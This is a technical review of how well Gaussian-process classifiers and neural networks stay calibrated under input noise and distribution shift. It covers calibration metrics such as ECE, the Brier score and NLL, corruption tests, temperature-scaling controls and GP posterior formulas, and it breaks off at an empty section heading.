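# Calibration under input noise and distribution shift: Gaussian-process classifiers and neural networks compared

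## Class probabilities, input noise and distribution shift

A probabilistic classifier takes a description of a case, the input, and returns a probability for each possible class. In medicine, the input might contain features such as a patient's age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values, and the classes might be "disease present" and "disease absent". If the classifier returns 0.9 for disease, a doctor would like that to mean that about nine in ten patients who get 0.9 are ill. A classifier with this property is calibrated.

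Calibration is harder to maintain when the measurements are noisier than in the training data, or when the patients come from another hospital. A Gaussian-process classifier averages over many possible functions from input to probability, while a neural network usually relies on one. The question here is whether this averaging gives better calibration under noise and shift.

### Accuracy, ranking and calibration

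Accuracy is the share of cases in which the class with the highest probability is the right one. Ranking ability is the tendency to give ill patients higher probabilities than healthy ones. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 means no ranking ability and 1 means a perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. A classifier that gives 0.7 to every ill patient and 0.3 to every healthy one is always right and ranks perfectly, but it is poorly calibrated because everyone who gets 0.7 is ill. A classifier that gives every patient the overall disease rate is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a doctor distinguish ill patients from healthy ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues,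 2019) makes this second point about calibration scores.

For two classes the formal definition is short. Let Y be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and let f(X) be the probability of disease that the classifier gives for input X. The classifier is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 (53 per cent) of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 per cent, so those forecasts were a little low. A single day could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of a long run of predictions.

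With more than two classes, calibration can mean several conditions of different strength. The strictest requires the whole list of class probabilities to match the class frequencies. A weaker, popular condition applies only to confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to the class it predicts. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this version, under which 80 of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. A model is overconfident if its mean confidence exceeds its accuracy and underconfident if its mean confidence is lower. One model can have both faults at different probabilities. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods that correct probabilities after training, gives the example of a model that returns 0.6 where the true frequency is 0.5 and 0.9 where it is 0.99. Scores such as the expected calibration error (ECE) reduce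 such patterns to one average.

### Kinds of noise and kinds of shift

Input noise is random error in the features, such as a blood-pressure cuff reading slightly high one minute and slightly low the next. Label noise is error in the recorded class, such as a wrong diagnosis in the training records. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, derive how each affects the frequencies that a classifier has to learn, and the effects differ in a way that matters for calibration.

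Under label noise, the recorded disease rate at a given input equals the true rate, plus the probability of a false positive label, minus the probability of a false negative one. If annotators flip one label in ten at random and the true rate is 0.9, the recorded rate is 0.9 + 0.01 − 0.09 = 0.82. A classifier that learns 0.82 exactly underestimates the true rate, and more records of the same quality will not correct the error.

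Input noise alone does not prevent a classifier from being calibrated. A noisy reading could have come from many true values, so the disease rate among patients with that reading is an average of the rates at those values. This average is usually less extreme than the rate at a precisely known value, which reduces accuracy, but it is still a real frequency that a classifier can learn.

Distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and the one in use. It comes in several forms:

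- In covariate shift the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays the same. A hospital with older patients is an example, provided that age and the other features carry the same risk there.
- In a prevalence shift the disease becomes more or less common, while ill patients look as ill patients did before. The same symptoms then carry a different risk.
- The relation itself can change, for instance when a new treatment lowers the risk that used to go with a laboratory value.
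- Some inputs belong to no class the model has seen.

Gruber and colleagues illustrate the difference between covariate shift and out-of-distribution inputs with a photographer who trains a classifier on animals from European cities and zoos, then takes it on safari. Seeing more elephants and fewer pigeons need not matter much in principle, because a picture of an elephant still deserves the label "elephant". A zebra is an out-of-distribution input, one unlike the training data. Zebras were absent from that data, so none of the classifier's labels is correct. Ovadia and colleagues treat such inputs separately from covariate shift because, without a correct label, one cannot compare accuracy with confidence and can only check whether confidence falls.

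Real distribution shifts rarely occur one at a time. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tested chest X-ray classifiers under simultaneous changes in scanner, population and prevalence.

### Why calibration on average need not survive a shift

Calibration is defined over groups of patients who receive the same predicted probability. The formal definition in *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) requires only that the average outcome rate in each group match that probability, so a model can be calibrated even if its predictions for individual patients are wrong, provided the errors cancel within each group.

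Suppose a classifier at one hospital gives a disease probability of 0.7 to two equally large groups of patients, older and younger. The true disease rate is 0.9 among the older patients and 0.5 among the younger. The average is 0.7, so the classifier is calibrated at this hospital. At a second hospital, each group has the same disease rate as before, but 20% of the patients are older and 80% are younger. The rate among patients who get 0.7 is now 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58, so the classifier is overconfident by 12 percentage points. If 80% were older and 20% younger, the rate would be 0.82 and the classifier would be underconfident.

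If age is among the features and the classifier fails to use it, this is a pure covariate shift, and a better classifier would have given the two groups probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and stayed calibrated under any mix of them. If nobody recorded age, the relation between the recorded features and the disease has itself changed between the hospitals, and no classifier restricted to those features could have stayed calibrated at both. In both cases, data from the first hospital show no miscalibration to correct, which is one reason to distrust corrections fitted on familiar data. Ovadia and colleagues tried temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's outputs by one number fitted on held-out data before converting them to probabilities. The network's calibration error was low on unshifted images and rose significantly as the distortion increased.

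### Noise in training and noise in use

The same logic distinguishes noise present in both training and use from noise that appears only in use. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) simulated a disease whose odds quadruple with each unit of a single predictor, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can use their set-up to calculate the effect of noise that appears only in use. For a reading of 2, a model fitted on exact measurements predicts odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If a clinic then uses an instrument whose random error also has standard deviation 1, half of the variance in its readings is error. Patients with a reading of 2 therefore have a true value of 1 on average, and their disease rate is only about 0.76. A model trained on the noisy readings could have learned this rate, but the model trained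 on exact measurements still predicts 0.94.

Luijken and colleagues found the same effect in larger simulations. They fitted logistic regressions on samples of 2,000 and tested them on new samples of 2,000, with 10,000 repetitions for each scenario. They measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predictions is right, below 1 when they are too extreme, and above 1 when they are too close to the average. With equal noise in both samples, the slope was 1.00. With more noise in the new sample, the median slope fell to 0.38 and the c-statistic dropped from 0.75 to 0.66. With less noise in the new sample, as better instruments would give, ranking improved (the c-statistic rose from 0.66 to 0.75) but calibration worsened (the slope rose to 3.1).

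Such mismatches in measurement are common. Research studies often average several blood-pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy clinic takes one. A validation study can miss the problem if it measures predictors the same way as the original study. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (Luijken, Song and Groenwold, 2022) examines this situation with body mass index as a predictor of diabetes.

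Noise that appears only after deployment is not strictly a covariate shift in the measured features, because a reading of 2 now carries a different risk than it did in training. Ovadia and colleagues nonetheless count corrupted images as covariate shift, which seems reasonable for mild corruption because a dog in a slightly blurred image is still recognisable as a dog.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

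A probability of 0.5 can reflect chance or ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome given the input, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge about the right model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word. In the clinic, input noise adds aleatoric uncertainty, because a blurred reading makes the outcome harder to predict even for someone who knows the disease well. Epistemic uncertainty is higher for a patient unlike any in the training data.

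The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one measures. Gruber and colleagues give the example of a die roll, which is random to an onlooker but predictable in principle to someone who could measure every rotation. Similarly, a new blood test may separate two groups of patients who had looked identical. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the distinction as a modelling convention, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers have assigned to them.

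In some cases more data does not remove epistemic uncertainty, although the term is commonly defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a yes-or-no outcome whose probability stays at 50% however much data of the ordinary kind is collected, although one observation of a different kind would settle it. This is a realistic concern for a classifier used at a new hospital, because more records from the old hospital may not reduce the relevant uncertainty.

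### The two families of classifier

A Gaussian-process classifier, or GP classifier, starts from a probability distribution over functions. Each function, called a latent function, assigns every input an unobserved real-valued score, which a fixed S-shaped curve turns into a class probability. The kernel sets how strongly the scores at two inputs are correlated, so that similar patients get similar scores. The training data make some functions more plausible and others less, and the updated distribution is called the posterior. For a new patient, the classifier averages the class probabilities over the posterior. Where training cases are dense, the plausible functions nearly agree. Far from the data, under the usual kernels, they differ widely again, and the average moves back towards its value before training, typically 0.5.

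A neural network passes the input through a series of layers, each of which combines the numbers it receives using adjustable weights and applies a simple nonlinear function. The final layer produces one score per class and converts the scores to probabilities. Training changes the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels, and normally ends with a single setting of the weights, which defines a single function. Many other settings might fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for an unusual patient, and the standard network's output does not reflect these differences.

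This is why researchers expected Bayesian averaging, which averages the predictions of many functions weighted by their posterior probability, to help. If half of the plausible functions give an unusual patient a probability of 0.95 and the other half give 0.15, each prediction is confident on its own, but the average is 0.55. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, note that many regard Gaussian processes and related methods as the "gold standard" for uncertainty, largely because their uncertainty grows where data are sparse.

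The same paper shows a weakness in this expectation with a small example. If the only patient observed is ill, the raw disease frequency is 1. A flat prior turns this into an estimate of 2/3, and a prior with a stronger pull towards 0.5 keeps the estimate closer to 0.5. The pull protects against confident errors, but it also biases the estimate. If the true rate in a sparsely sampled region is 0.9, an estimate near 0.5 is underconfident. A classifier can therefore be cautious far from the data without being well calibrated, and Grefsrud and colleagues assess the two properties separately.

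### A short history of the question

Gillis and Trappenberg trace the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to David MacKay's work of 1992 and Radford Neal's of 1995. Ordinary networks did not at first seem to need this treatment, because a 2005 study by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found them typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues showed that newer networks could be poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average confidence of an old five-layer network closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident.

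In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared methods under distribution shift on images, text and advertising data. Deep ensembles, which average the probabilities of several networks trained from different random starts, performed best under strong image distortions. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that most newer image models were only slightly overconfident on familiar data, but became more so as the data moved away from the training distribution. In 2025 Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts. They got the best calibration from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of data. They also found that improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data.

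Neither of these large comparisons includes GP classifiers. Ovadia and colleagues tried scalable versions but found them hard to train on 37 million advertising records or on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, and Roschewitz and colleagues studied only neural networks. Grefsrud and colleagues compared a GP classifier with neural networks, but on synthetic data with two features and at most 10,000 training cases.

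## How calibration is measured, and how the measures mislead

Every measure of calibration has to pool many predictions, and the way it pools them can change which of two classifiers looks better.

### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

A reliability diagram groups test predictions into bins by confidence, such as 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.7, and plots the accuracy in each bin against the bin's mean confidence. For a calibrated classifier, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. The diagram shows at which confidence levels calibration errors occur, but not how many patients they affect unless it also gives the number of predictions in each bin.

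The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. If there are n predictions in all and n_m of them fall in bin m, with mean confidence conf_m and accuracy acc_m, then

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|,

where the sum runs over the bins. Because of the absolute value, ECE gives the size of the errors without their direction. The signed calibration gap gives the direction:

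signed gap = mean confidence − accuracy.

It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues report both measures for satellite image classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026).

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. Sixty have confidence 0.95, and 51 of these are correct, an accuracy of 0.85. The other forty have confidence 0.65, and 28 are correct, an accuracy of 0.70. The classifier is overconfident by 0.10 in the larger group and underconfident by 0.05 in the smaller one, so

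ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Mean confidence is 0.83 and overall accuracy is 0.79, so the signed gap is only 0.04, while the ECE is 0.08. The signed gap is smaller because overconfidence in some bins partly cancels underconfidence in others. For two-class problems, *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which are 0.06 and 0.02 in this example. Their sum is the ECE and their difference is the signed gap. If all bins are overconfident, or all are underconfident, one part is zero and the ECE equals the size of the signed gap.

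### The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood

Proper scoring rules need no bins, because they compare each probability directly with the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, let p_i be the predicted probability in case i, and let y_i be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The Brier score is the mean squared difference:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

If the true probability is q and the classifier reports p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The classifier cannot change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p = q, so reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. With several classes, the score sums the squared differences over the classes. Lehmann and colleagues use this sum, which ranges from 0 to 2, while Ovadia and colleagues divide it by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

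The Brier score splits into three terms:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group and the overall frequency, and is high when the classifier separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the overall frequency, and depends only on the data.

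If the event in the example is "the prediction is correct", the reliability term is 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0070. The resolution term is 0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.09² = 0.0054, and the uncertainty term is 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.1659. The Brier score is therefore 0.1675. A classifier that made the same predictions with a confidence of 0.79 for all of them would score 0.1659, which is slightly better. The original classifier separates safer predictions from riskier ones, but its miscalibration raises the score by more than this separation lowers it. Changing its two confidence values to 0.85 and 0.70 would remove the reliability term and lower the score to 0.1605.

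The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −ln p over the test cases, where p is the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. It is also a proper scoring rule, but it has no upper limit, so confident errors can raise it sharply. Before averaging, a two-class classifier's error at confidence 0.95 contributes 0.90 to the Brier score and 3.0 to the NLL, and an error at confidence 0.99 contributes 0.98 and 4.6. According to Ovadia and colleagues, the NLL can overemphasise very small probabilities, while the Brier score is insensitive to them. For instance, reporting a probability of 0.01 for a disease whose true probability is 0.001 raises the expected Brier score by less than 0.0001, although the reported risk is ten times too high.

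Neither score measures calibration alone. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a large squared error can come from a poor model or from a nearly random outcome, and that the score does not distinguish the two. Input noise makes outcomes harder to predict, so it raises the lowest score that any classifier could reach. A worse NLL on noisy inputs therefore does not prove miscalibration, and it is more informative to compare two classifiers on the same noisy inputs. Even then, accuracy accounts for much of the difference in score. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that both scores correlated closely with the error rate across image models, and used regression to remove the effect of error rate before comparing the models.

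### The faults of ECE

ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. If the two groups in the example shared one bin, ECE would be 0.04 instead of 0.08, because opposite errors inside a bin cancel. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that this cancellation can hide miscalibration. Narrower bins reduce the problem, but they leave fewer predictions in each bin, which biases ECE upward.

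This second bias comes from chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 1,500 predictions, which fall into 15 bins of 100, and its accuracy is near 0.8 in each bin. The observed accuracy in a bin then has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 and differs from the true value by about 0.03 on average. Because ECE averages absolute differences, they do not cancel, and the measured ECE is about 0.03 even though the true calibration error is zero. With 15,000 predictions it would be about 0.01. These amounts matter because half of the two-class classifiers in the benchmark of Berta and colleagues had a true calibration error below about 0.012.

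The chance bias also depends on accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* derives the bias for the squared version of ECE, where the bias in each bin is the variance of the difference between confidence and correctness, divided by the number of predictions in the bin. When accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the variance of correctness alone rises from 0.09 to 0.24. Noise that makes a classifier less accurate can therefore raise its measured ECE even if its calibration is unchanged. In the same paper, more accurate models of one family had lower or higher ECE depending on the number of bins.

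Even with unlimited data, a tiny change in the predictions can also cause a large change in ECE. Gopalan and Hu describe a population with two equally common kinds of patient, one always healthy and the other always ill. A predictor that gives everyone 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but one that gives 0.499 to the healthy and 0.501 to the ill has an ECE of 0.499. The binned ECE of the second predictor depends on the number of bins. With an even number of equally wide bins, a boundary falls at 0.5 and the binned ECE is close to one half. With an odd number, both values fall in the middle bin and the binned ECE is zero.

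The usual form of ECE also depends only on the class with the highest probability. A classifier that gives pneumonia 0.6, tuberculosis 0.3 and cancer 0.1 gets the same ECE as one that swaps the last two numbers, though a doctor might order different tests for the two sets of probabilities.

Finally, a model can have a low ECE without being useful. One that always reports the base rate gets a perfect ECE. Lehmann and colleagues tested a baseline that applies a simple classifier to image features from random, untrained filters. Its accuracy was 0.74, against 0.85 for networks trained on satellite and aerial images, but its ECE was nearly as good, at 0.039 against 0.034. Grefsrud and colleagues add that scores averaged over a whole test set are insensitive to outliers, because ordinary cases dominate the average. If Gaussian processes are better mainly far from the training data, an ECE on an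 ordinary test set will hardly show it.

### Proposed repairs

Some fixes keep the bins but improve the estimate. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, which avoids nearly empty bins. ECE-sweep, used in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), increases the number of bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next. Debiased estimators subtract an estimate of the chance variation. In a synthetic test with four classes, *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) found that ordinary ECE changed by up to 0.02 as the number of bins varied from 5 to 50, while the debiased version stayed stable. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that a binned squared error remains biased in finite samples, but that the bias becomes negligible when there are few bins relative to the number of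 predictions.

Class-wise estimators calculate an error for every class and average the results, so they also cover the classes that the model did not predict. With many classes, most predicted probabilities are tiny, and their small errors dilute the average. *h-calibration* (2025) describes variants that address this by counting only predictions above a threshold. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* also warns that averaging over classes can hide severe miscalibration in one of them.

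The smooth calibration error avoids the sudden jumps. Gopalan and Hu show that the exact ECE is the largest possible average of w(p) × (y − p), where p is the predicted probability, y is the outcome and w can be any function with values between −1 and 1. In the example with healthy and ill patients, w can jump from −1 at 0.499 to 1 at 0.501, which gives the error of 0.499. The smooth calibration error also requires that w change no faster than p. Between 0.499 and 0.501, w can then change by at most 0.002, so the error shrinks to about 0.0005.

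A related measure, the distance from calibration, is the average amount by which the predictions would have to change to become perfectly calibrated. In the same example it is 0.001, because moving both values to 0.5 is enough. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) uses this distance as the standard for judging other measures. The smooth calibration error meets this standard, but ordinary ECE and binning do not. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) explains that no method using only predictions and outcomes can estimate the distance more closely than within a quadratic factor, and that the smooth error is essentially the best approximation. Up to constants, a smooth error of 0.01 is therefore compatible with a distance of about 0.1.

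However, the large ECE in the example reflects a real loss. Suppose a treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 0.6. A doctor who took the predictions at face value would treat nobody, while a doctor who knew that 0.501 always meant illness would treat every ill patient and no healthy one. Gopalan and Hu consider how much a person can lose by trusting miscalibrated predictions, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. The largest possible loss lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. The smooth error is more stable than ECE but less closely tied to losses from decisions.

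Berta and colleagues estimate the ECE without bins. They fit a recalibration function, which maps each predicted probability to a corrected one, on four fifths of the test data. For each prediction in the remaining fifth, they record the outcome minus the prediction if the function corrects upwards, and the prediction minus the outcome if it corrects downwards. They repeat this for each fifth and average the results. Chance patterns in the fitting data do not recur in the held-out data, so on average the estimate cannot exceed the true error.

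To test this method, they simulated outcomes for the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers, so that they knew the true error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and evaluation overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of trials, compared with 13 to 34% for the versions of the new method. But plain ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the standard version of the new method. With more than two classes, the new method was clearly the most accurate, though in the median case it recovered only 72% of the true error.

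Recent recommendations vary with their purpose. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* favours debiased ECE for reports, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* favours measures with guarantees about distance, and Berta and colleagues favour their own estimator. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend reporting several metrics, testing under shift, and comparing methods that use equal amounts of computation where possible. For comparing a GP classifier with a neural network on two-class medical data, ECE with equal-mass bins seems good enough, provided that accuracy, the signed gap and a proper score are reported with it.

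### Tests with graded corruption

To test calibration under shift, researchers usually train and tune a classifier on clean data, then distort the test inputs in steps, from mild to severe, and record accuracy and calibration at each step. They do not refit anything, including corrections such as temperature scaling, because in practice nobody has labelled examples of the shift in advance.

Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 types of distortion at five intensities each, producing 80 distorted versions of every test set. Lehmann and colleagues corrupted satellite images with sensor noise, motion blur over 3 to 21 pixels, and clouds covering from about 20% of the image to all of it, each at five intensities. They corrupted the raw images before rescaling the pixel values with statistics from the training set. A deployed system has only those statistics, so the mismatch between them and the corrupted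 images is part of the shift.

Lehmann and colleagues tested 16 encoders, the parts of networks that turn images into features, each with a simple final layer. Mean accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 at the third grade of cloud and 0.15 at the fifth. The signed gap was positive for almost every model and grew with severity. The models' ranking by ECE on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking at the third grade of cloud (rank correlation 0.07, where 1 means the same order). In tests on small photographs, *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) also found that ECE rose with severity for every correction method it compared.

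Synthetic corruptions only approximate real shifts. The grades are also not physical units, and they differ between datasets because Lehmann and colleagues adjusted the opacity of the clouds to each one. Very severe corruption makes ECE misleading. At the fifth grade of sensor noise, mean accuracy was 0.08. When almost every prediction is wrong, ECE is little more than the mean confidence, so any model with low confidence scores well.

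### When underconfidence looks like robustness

A model that is underconfident on clean inputs can appear better calibrated under shift even if its confidence does not respond to the shift. Suppose corruption reduces accuracy from 0.90 to 0.40, and a model has confidence 0.60 in every prediction throughout. Its ECE is 0.30 on clean inputs, zero at the severity where accuracy is 0.60, and 0.20 where accuracy is 0.40.

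Now take a model with the same accuracy whose confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.65. It is perfectly calibrated on clean inputs, and its confidence falls half as much as its accuracy. Yet its ECE on the corrupted inputs is 0.25, worse than that of the model with constant confidence. A proper score does not remove the problem. If we again score whether the prediction is correct, the Brier score on corrupted inputs is 0.28 for the constant model and 0.30 for the responsive one. The signed gap is more informative because, for the constant model, it moves from −0.30 to +0.20, a change equal to the full fall in accuracy.

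*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found this pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, a family of image models. They were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE could fall as corruption increased. The likely cause was label smoothing, a training method that replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value. The researchers then trained similar networks with different amounts of smoothing. Before any correction, the best amount seemed to depend on the level of corruption. After temperature scaling on clean images, the networks without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level.

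*Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) proposes a different remedy, based on tests with question-answering models. Its measure, MacroCE, averages the confidence error separately over correct and incorrect predictions, then gives the two averages equal weight. A model with constant confidence 0.60 is off by 0.40 when correct and by 0.60 when wrong, so its MacroCE is 0.50 at any accuracy. MacroCE therefore penalizes constant confidence even when the model's accuracy is also 0.60 and it is perfectly calibrated. It measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a different property from calibration.

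### A softened network as a control

A GP classifier's low ECE is easy to misread, because its averaging can pull probabilities towards 0.5. If it has a lower ECE than a network on noisy inputs, its confidence may have responded better to the noise, or it may have been lower on all inputs. Separating these explanations requires comparing the GP classifier with a network whose confidence has been lowered on all inputs, with no other change.

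Raising a network's temperature, the number T that divides its outputs, can give it the same signed gap as the GP classifier. A T above 1 lowers confidence on every input but leaves the order of the classes, and therefore accuracy, unchanged. One chooses T on clean held-out data so that the two gaps match, then keeps it fixed while testing both models on corrupted inputs. Matching the gap is better than matching mean confidence because the two models may differ in accuracy. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (2022) uses binary search to match a network's mean confidence to its accuracy, which works because confidence always falls as T rises. The same search can find the T that matches the GP classifier's gap.

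In an invented two-class example, both models have accuracy 0.90 on clean inputs and 0.65 on noisy ones, and each model's confidence is constant within each kind of input. On clean inputs, the network's confidence is 0.95 and the GP classifier's is 0.80. Temperature scaling with T = 2.12 lowers the network's confidence to 0.80 as well.

| Model | Confidence, clean | Signed gap, clean | Confidence, noisy | Signed gap, noisy |
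|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.88 | +0.23 |
| Softened network | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.72 | +0.07 |
| GP classifier | 0.80 | −0.10 | 0.66 | +0.01 |

On noisy inputs, the GP classifier beats the original network by 0.22. The softened network achieves 0.16 of this improvement using a single number that does not depend on the noise. Only the remaining 0.06 is evidence that the GP classifier's confidence responds better to noisy inputs. If the GP classifier's confidence on these inputs had been 0.72, its whole advantage would have come from being less confident in general.

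Temperature scaling both models on clean data is a useful companion test. It brings each model's confidence close to its best level before the corruption begins, which removes the difference in caution between them. A method that wins only because its predictions are cautious loses its advantage in both tests.

Results from two studies give reason to run such controls. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that some earlier methods improved calibration on shifted data but made it significantly worse on familiar data, as lowering confidence on all inputs would also do. Lehmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the final layer of their networks with a GP classifier. ECE roughly halved under heavy cloud, but on clean images it was about 0.108, against 0.036 for the ordinary final layer. They also tested temperature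 scaling, but they chose the temperature to fit clean images, so their comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement they could have matched by lowering the ordinary network's confidence.

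## How a Gaussian-process classifier forms its probabilities

Averaging over the posterior lowers a GP classifier's confidence by an amount that depends on how informative the training data are about the input. Temperature scaling, by contrast, lowers a network's confidence by the same rule for every input.

### The prior over latent functions

The prior, which is the classifier's distribution over latent functions before training, is a Gaussian process. This means that the latent values at any finite list of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The mean is usually zero everywhere, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the latent values at x and x′. A latent value of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.5, so a zero mean favours neither class.

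A popular choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²)).

Here ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, ℓ is the lengthscale and s is the output scale. The lengthscale sets how quickly the correlation between latent values falls with distance. The correlation is 0.61 for inputs one lengthscale apart, 0.14 at two lengthscales and 0.01 at three. The classifier overfits if the lengthscale is too short, because each training case affects only its closest neighbours, and misses real differences between patients if it is too long.

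The output scale s sets how extreme the probabilities can be. Before the classifier is fitted to any data, s = 1 puts about 95% of the latent values at any input between −2 and 2, so the corresponding probabilities are between 0.12 and 0.88. With s = 5, more than half of the probabilities are above 0.95 or below 0.05.

Practitioners usually choose ℓ and s by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability the model assigns to all the training labels before learning from them. In *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, Williams and Barber (1998) also gave each feature its own lengthscale, so that the classifier could learn to ignore irrelevant features, and averaged predictions over many plausible kernel settings instead of using only the best one.

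### From latent values to labels

The likelihood connects the latent function to the labels. With two classes, each label is a Bernoulli draw, a biased coin toss, with

P(y = 1 | f(x)) = sigmoid(f(x)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(x))).

Some researchers replace the sigmoid with the probit function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. It has a similar S shape and allows some of the later integrals to be solved exactly. Given the latent function, the labels are independent, so the likelihood of the training set is a product with one factor per case.

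With more than two classes, the model has one latent function f_c for each class c. The softmax function turns their values into probabilities by dividing each exp(f_c) by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. *Multi-class Gaussian Process Classification with Noisy Inputs* (Villacampa-Calvo, Zaldívar and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a likelihood that includes label noise. Under this likelihood, the true class is the one with the highest latent value, but the recorded label is wrong with a small probability.

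### The posterior and its cost

Let f now be the list of latent values at the N training inputs, and let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between them. Writing the two labels as +1 and −1, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | y) = N(f; 0, K) × Π sigmoid(y_i f_i) / Z,

where N(f; 0, K) is the Gaussian prior and Z is the marginal likelihood. In regression with Gaussian noise, the prior and every factor of the likelihood are Gaussian, so the posterior is Gaussian too and has a simple formula. In classification, each label multiplies the prior by an S-shaped curve. The curve almost removes latent values with the wrong sign and hardly changes large values with the right sign. The result is a skewed distribution that belongs to no standard family, and calculating Z requires an integral over N dimensions with no closed form.

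Even with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the classifier has to solve linear systems that involve an N × N matrix, where N is the number of training cases. Standard methods need time proportional to N³ and memory proportional to N², so doubling the number of cases makes the computation take about eight times as long. Villacampa-Calvo and colleagues put the practical limit at a few thousand cases. Zheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Bayesian Gaussian Process Classification for Cancer Histopathology*, use a training set of 262,144 tissue images. The kernel matrix for that set would have 69 billion entries and occupy about 550 gigabytes at eight bytes per entry.

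Given a Gaussian approximation, the latent value for a new patient x* is also Gaussian, with mean m and variance v:

m = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ a,

v = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*.

The vector k* holds the kernel values between the new patient and the training patients, and a is the approximate posterior mean of the training latent values. The diagonal matrix W measures how tightly each label constrains its latent value. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the training data.

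### Averaging the probabilities

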